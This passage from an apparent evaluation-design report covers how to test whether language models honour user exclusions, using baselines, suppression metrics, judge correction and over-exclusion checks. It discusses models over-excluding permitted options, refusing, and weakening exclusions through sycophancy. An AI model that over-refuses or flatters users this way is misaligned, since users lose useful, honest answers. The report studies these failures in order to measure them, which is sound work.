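The last three rows are meant to keep the model from learning to avoid an option even when the exclusion doesn't apply. Agarwal suggests putting both situations, where the exclusion applies and where it doesn't, into a single training example so the model must distinguish them. A direct request for a jazz brunch tests a lifted exclusion better than another request for a general plan, because a general plan can reasonably leave out jazz even when the user permits it.

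For the version without an exclusion, rewarding the model for including jazz every time would create a new habit if the original model suggested it in only 60% of plans. Developers could instead penalize the model for moving away from its original probabilities on these requests. Agarwal's GRPO training already had a general penalty of this kind and still produced a blanket habit, so the penalty would probably have to be stronger here.

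To score the other versions, code could check for named items and a judge model could check for the topic. A quality threshold could rule out empty plans. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, because the judge in VerIF's preliminary test often failed.

Developers would also have to reserve some options, phrasings and kinds of pressure for testing. Castricato and colleagues did this with some of their pairs, but they should also have tested the pairs used in training without a ban, to see whether the model had started to avoid those options in general.

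## Designing a test of faithful exclusion

A test of faithful exclusion should measure how much an exclusion changes what a model writes. The lapse rate alone doesn't show this, because it also depends on how likely the model was to suggest the option without the exclusion. The design below is untested and combines methods from several studies. In a typical item, the user asks for a weekend plan, a recipe or a program in a conversation where they have turned down an option.

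### Measuring the default first

The tester first sends each request many times without the exclusion and counts how often each option appears. Defaults differ between models, so each model needs its own baseline. Neutral text of the same length should take the exclusion's place, so that the two versions differ only in content. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, used such placeholders to measure how rules affect generated code. In a small check on ten rules, deleting a rule and replacing it with a placeholder led to the same conclusion about its effect no more often than expected by chance.

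The tester then adds the exclusion and computes

suppression = 1 − (rate with the exclusion / rate without it)

The table applies this to three invented results.

| Excluded option | Rate without the exclusion | Rate with it | Suppression | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, weekend in New Orleans | 60% | 9% | 85% | 2.7 |
| Jazz, weekend in Reykjavik | 5% | 3% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Jazz, hiking trip | 2% | 3% | −50% | −0.4 |

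The model brings up jazz despite the exclusion three times as often in New Orleans as in Reykjavik, but the exclusion reduces mentions of jazz far more in New Orleans. On the hiking trip, the exclusion makes the model more likely to bring up jazz, which can't be seen from the 3% lapse rate alone. The tester should report the lapse rate as well as suppression, because a traveller who dislikes jazz cares how often it comes up, regardless of what the model would have done without the exclusion.

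Equal suppression can also hide effects of different sizes. A fall from 90% to 45% and one from 10% to 5% both halve the probability, but the first lowers the log-odds by 2.4 and the second by only 0.7. Log-odds are better for comparing options with different baselines. Rana subtracts one probability from the other and compares words with similar semantic pressure (P0). The grouping matters because a word that starts at 5% can't fall by more than five points.

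Options with low baselines take many replies to test. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 independent replies with the exclusion and 1,500 without it, while a dozen or so of each would usually reveal a fall from 60% to 9%. Most of the test should therefore use options with baselines between about 20% and 90%. A smaller set of unlikely options, with many more replies for each, can test for priming.

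A baseline is just as important when the excluded option is the model's own earlier choice. In the edit-catalog experiment, Chen and colleagues took situations in which a model had already seen edits fail and removed the history. Across the three models, the failed edits were chosen in 51% of cases without the history and 30% with it, but the effect differed by model. The history made Gemma and Qwen less likely to choose those edits, by 57 and 36 percentage points respectively, and made Mistral 31 points more likely to choose them.

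### Changing one suspected cause at a time

In the basic conversation, the user excludes a popular option by name, nobody has proposed it, and the request follows almost at once. Each further version changes one feature:

- **Strength of the default.** The tester excludes a less popular option from the same request. If jazz appears in 60% of plans and a ghost tour in 25%, excluding each in turn avoids having to change the city.
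- **Name or description.** The user describes the option without naming it. A description still brings the idea to mind, so this tests only the effect of the name.
- **Distance.** Unrelated text of medium or great length separates the exclusion from the request. The plans should have a fixed length, so that only the distance changes.
- **Later pressure.** The user adds "Make Saturday night more exciting", where the basic version has a neutral message of the same length.
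- **Who introduced the option.** The assistant or the user proposes a jazz club before the user rejects it. The tester writes this proposal into the conversation, since a model's own spontaneous proposals would mostly be strong defaults.

Testing every combination would take 72 versions (2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3), whereas changing one feature at a time takes eight. Running 200 requests in each of the eight versions, with and without the exclusion, and collecting four replies each time gives 12,800 replies per model. This smaller design misses causes that have an effect only in combination, such as pressure that matters only after a long gap, so a few combined versions are worth adding.

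Each version needs its own baseline because the changes can also affect how often the model picks the option when nothing is excluded. Suppose the request for a more exciting Saturday raises the probability of jazz from 60% to 75% when nothing is excluded, and from 9% to 17% when jazz is excluded. Lapses nearly double, but the exclusion lowers the log-odds of jazz by about 2.7 with or without the request, so the request has made jazz more likely without weakening the exclusion.

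The test of naming also needs a control in which the user mentions jazz without excluding it. Chen and colleagues ran an equivalent control by listing the failed edits without stating their status. This lowered repeats by six points, a change that could be due to chance. Saying that the edits had been rejected or were already in use lowered repeats by a further 16 points, so stating their status had a much clearer effect than naming them.

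### Asking what the model remembers

A separate recall question can show whether the model still has access to the exclusion. The tester copies the conversation just before the final request and, as in Kruthof's test of research proposals, asks the question in the copy: "What have I asked you to leave out?" An open question is better than "Did I exclude jazz?", which a model that tends to say yes would pass. Some conversations should contain no exclusion, to catch models that invent one.

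A model can correctly recall which rules apply and still follow ones that don't. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list which of the user's rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. It did so without error in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rule, yet its replies followed 26% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11% before training.

The results for recall and for the different versions can then be read together.

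| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Almost no suppression for any option, and recall answers that turn the exclusion into a request | Misread negation |
| More lapses for popular options, with a similar fall in log-odds for all of them | A strong default |
| The option appears more often after a named exclusion than with none, and a description avoids the rise | Priming by the name |
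| A smaller fall in log-odds when the assistant had proposed the option | Copying of earlier text |
| More lapses after neutral text, and recall fails | The exclusion has left the context, or the model can't find it |
| More lapses after neutral text, recall is correct, and only repeating the exclusion helps | Dilution |
| The same, but a general reminder to consider earlier preferences is enough | The model did not connect the exclusion with the request |
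| More lapses after the pressing request, with the same fall in log-odds | The request made the option more attractive |
| More lapses after the pressing request, with a smaller fall in log-odds | The request weakened the exclusion, through sycophancy or a belief that the exclusion no longer holds |

Several patterns may appear at once, and no row is conclusive by itself. For instance, a smaller fall in log-odds after the assistant's proposal could also mean that the model tends to stick to advice it has given.

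### Deciding what counts as a lapse

Searching a plan for the exact words "jazz clubs" misses a "Dixieland brunch" and wrongly counts "I've left out the jazz clubs". Zhu avoided the second error by examining what the generated code did, so a comment about a withdrawn function didn't count as a use of it. When checked against human verdicts on 182 programs, the detector found every real case and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate mentions. Prose is harder to check, but a second model could extract the recommended venues from each plan, and the tester could compare them with a list people had prepared. The surrounding explanations would then not affect the score.

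Some replies fall between a recommendation and a harmless mention, such as "there's also a famous jazz club, if you change your mind". These should have their own category, because discarding them would change the rates by different amounts for different models.

The tester should decide before the test begins whether "no jazz" rules out a blues bar. The simplest solution is to have the simulated user state the boundary, as in "no jazz, but other live music is fine". A few items can leave the boundary vague on purpose, and the tester should score them separately.

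A judge model will still have to handle many replies, and high overall accuracy can be misleading. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 settings of judge models with human verdicts on 653 requirements. The replies fully met 85.0% of the requirements, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the human verdicts that often. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Judges were weakest on partly met requirements, which they tended to pass as fully met. When given the same question five times, judges changed their verdict at least once on 3% to 35% of requirements, depending on the judge.

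### Correcting the judge with human ratings

DriftBench's two judges disagreed so much about severity that agreement between models is no substitute for human ratings. People who don't know which version produced a reply should rate a sample. Their ratings give the judge's sensitivity, the share of real lapses it flags, and its specificity, the share of acceptable replies it clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an established correction that, applied to lapses, becomes

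true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If the true rate of jazz falls from 60% to 9%, the measured rate will fall from 56% to about 13%, and measured suppression will be 77% instead of 85%. The distortion is worse for rare options. If the true rate falls from 5% to 3%, the measured rate will fall from 9.3% to 7.6%, and measured suppression will be 18% instead of 40%. The correction recovers the true figures in both cases.

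Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors doesn't give a reliable estimate when the judge misses most lapses. In Kruthof's study, human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judge model gave low scores to only five of these and cleared 77 of the other 79. That is a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 97%, so the correction's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is only about 0.14, and each additional percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by about seven points.

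The human sample also has to be large enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a flagged rate of 30%. Even with unlimited replies to judge, it takes about 200 human ratings to narrow the interval to less than ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small samples make corrected estimates unstable.

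At a lapse rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 replies would contain about ten lapses, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Replies from the runs without an exclusion include jazz much more often, but it is usually obvious in them, whereas a lapse under an exclusion may be a passing suggestion or a renamed venue. The raters therefore need replies from both kinds of run, and the tester should compare the judge's errors in the two groups before combining them.

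### Intervals over prompts

Sampling 20 replies to one prompt gives a lot of information about that prompt but little about others. Suppose a test has 50 prompts with 20 replies each, and the lapse rate is 10%. If all 1,000 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±2 percentage points. If each prompt produced either all lapses or none, the test would effectively have only 50 observations, and the interval would widen to about ±8 points.

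Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the replies to each question before computing the standard error, accounting for groups of related questions, and comparing two conditions question by question. On one reading test, accounting for these groups made the standard error three times as large. Miller also calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two replies per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More replies can never reduce it by more than two thirds, so after a few replies per question, adding new questions helps more than adding replies.

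The simplest way to calculate a 95% interval for suppression is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's results with and without the exclusion together, then recompute suppression and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Prompts on the same topic, such as ten about jazz, should be resampled as one group, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does. The human ratings need resampling too, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty about the judge. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual shortcut formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

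### Over-exclusion and PairPref

A model could avoid every lapse by never mentioning jazz to anyone, so the test must also include cases where leaving jazz out is wrong. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides 1,227 pairs of situations built for this purpose. In each pair, the user's preference and request are the same and only the circumstances differ, so that the preference should guide one answer but not the other.

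In one pair of situations, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee. At a market counter, the user asks what to order. The credit on the user's wristband covers anything in the first situation but only the self-serve urn in the second. Given four replies to choose from, Claude Opus 5 chose the pour-over in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another café.

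When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both situations correctly in 4% to 18%. Opus 5 succeeded on 66% of pairs when it chose between replies and on 9% when it wrote its own. A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate when writing from 18% to 27%.

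Lu and colleagues also ran six of the models without the stored preference as a baseline. When the preference should not have guided the answer, the models' average scores for following it ranged from 8 to 16 out of 100 without the stored preference and from 65 to 84 with it. The stored preference, not the models' ordinary habits, therefore caused most of the unwanted use.

The exact failure rates are less certain. A language model scored the written answers, and nobody checked those scores against human ratings. Some pairs also have a debatable expected answer, since a person who drinks only pour-over coffee might well prefer to skip the urn. Most importantly for exclusions, many of the preferences are likes, such as a taste for very hot food.

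A test of exclusions can use the same method with a plan for a friend who loves jazz. It should also include conversations in which the user lifts the exclusion, and others that check whether the model still suggests similar options the user allows. If blues bars appear in 30% of plans before the user says "no jazz, but other live music is fine" and in 10% afterwards, the model is probably leaving out too much.

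Omissions are hard to judge one reply at a time. Varshney and Yadav count a model as still following a withdrawn rule only if ordinary replies would satisfy that rule by chance at most 10% of the time. Few exclusions qualify. If jazz appears in 60% of plans by default, the other 40% satisfy "no jazz" by chance. The tester has to compare rates instead:

over-exclusion = 1 − (rate after the user lifts the exclusion / rate when there was none)

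If jazz returns to only 36% of plans after the user says it is fine again, over-exclusion is 40%. Zhu's results suggest testing for over-exclusion with several exclusions at once. As the number of coding rules increased from two to eight, an 8-billion-parameter model went from obeying a withdrawn rule 1% of the time to 40%, while two stronger models did not obey withdrawn rules at all.

### Usefulness, openness and persistence

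Each kind of situation needs its own definition of success.

| Situation | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The exclusion holds and there are good alternatives | A useful plan without jazz | A jazz club, an empty plan or a refusal |
| The request is impossible without the excluded option | An open statement of the conflict, with a question or an alternative | Jazz included without comment, or a different request answered without comment |
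| The exclusion does not apply | A plan that suits the friend | Jazz left out because the user dislikes it |
| The user has lifted the exclusion | A jazz brunch when the user asks for one | Continued avoidance |

To score usefulness, people or a judge can blindly compare each plan with one written without the exclusion. The main result should be the share of replies that are useful and respect the exclusion. A refusal should count against usefulness but not as a lapse, because the banned-letter tests showed how much refusals can distort a lapse rate.

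*RPCBench* (2026), a test of recommendation systems, has a suitable scale for scoring responses to impossible requests. A model earns two points for a specific clarifying question that identifies the actual problem, one for a vague question, and none if it doesn't ask. A refusal earns full marks only if it gives a clear and specific reason.

The test must also score every reply up to the point where the user lifts the exclusion. *ComplexIF* (2026) scores only the final reply, which, according to its documentation, can't show whether a model followed a rule "throughout the conversation". Compliance at a given point can be much higher than compliance across a whole conversation. Before training, the Llama model that Varshney and Yadav tested followed 79% of the rules in force at any given time, but only 27.5% of its conversations were error-free.

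### Existing benchmarks

Several benchmarks contain parts of this design, but none of those in the table covers all of it.

| Benchmark | What it offers | What a test of rejected options would add |
|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* (2026) | Users who reject a recommended place and add a requirement | Later requests that could bring the place back, and over-exclusion |
| PairPref, by Lu and colleagues | The same preference where it should and should not apply, with a check that the answer fits | Rejected suggestions, and long gaps |
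| StateWise, by Varshney and Yadav | Rules that the user adds, changes and withdraws, scored at every turn | Excluded topics and items in place of mostly formatting rules |
| RELAPSE-Code, by Zhu | Placeholders, withdrawn rules and a tested detector | Rules to leave something out |
| DriftBench, by Kruthof | Later pressure, neutral controls and a recall question | Baselines for each option, and lifted exclusions |

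*SEQUOR* (2026) also changes the rules during a conversation, sometimes telling the model to forget all the earlier ones.

TRACE, a test of travel recommendations, is the closest to the New Orleans example. After a user rejected a place and added a requirement, GPT-5.4 mini's next recommendation was correct in 98.8% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was correct in 81.2%, but it used a smaller database of places, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Testing GPT-5.4 mini's first reply after a rejection again would reveal little. A new test should concentrate on later replies, when the user has moved on and makes a request that the rejected place would satisfy.
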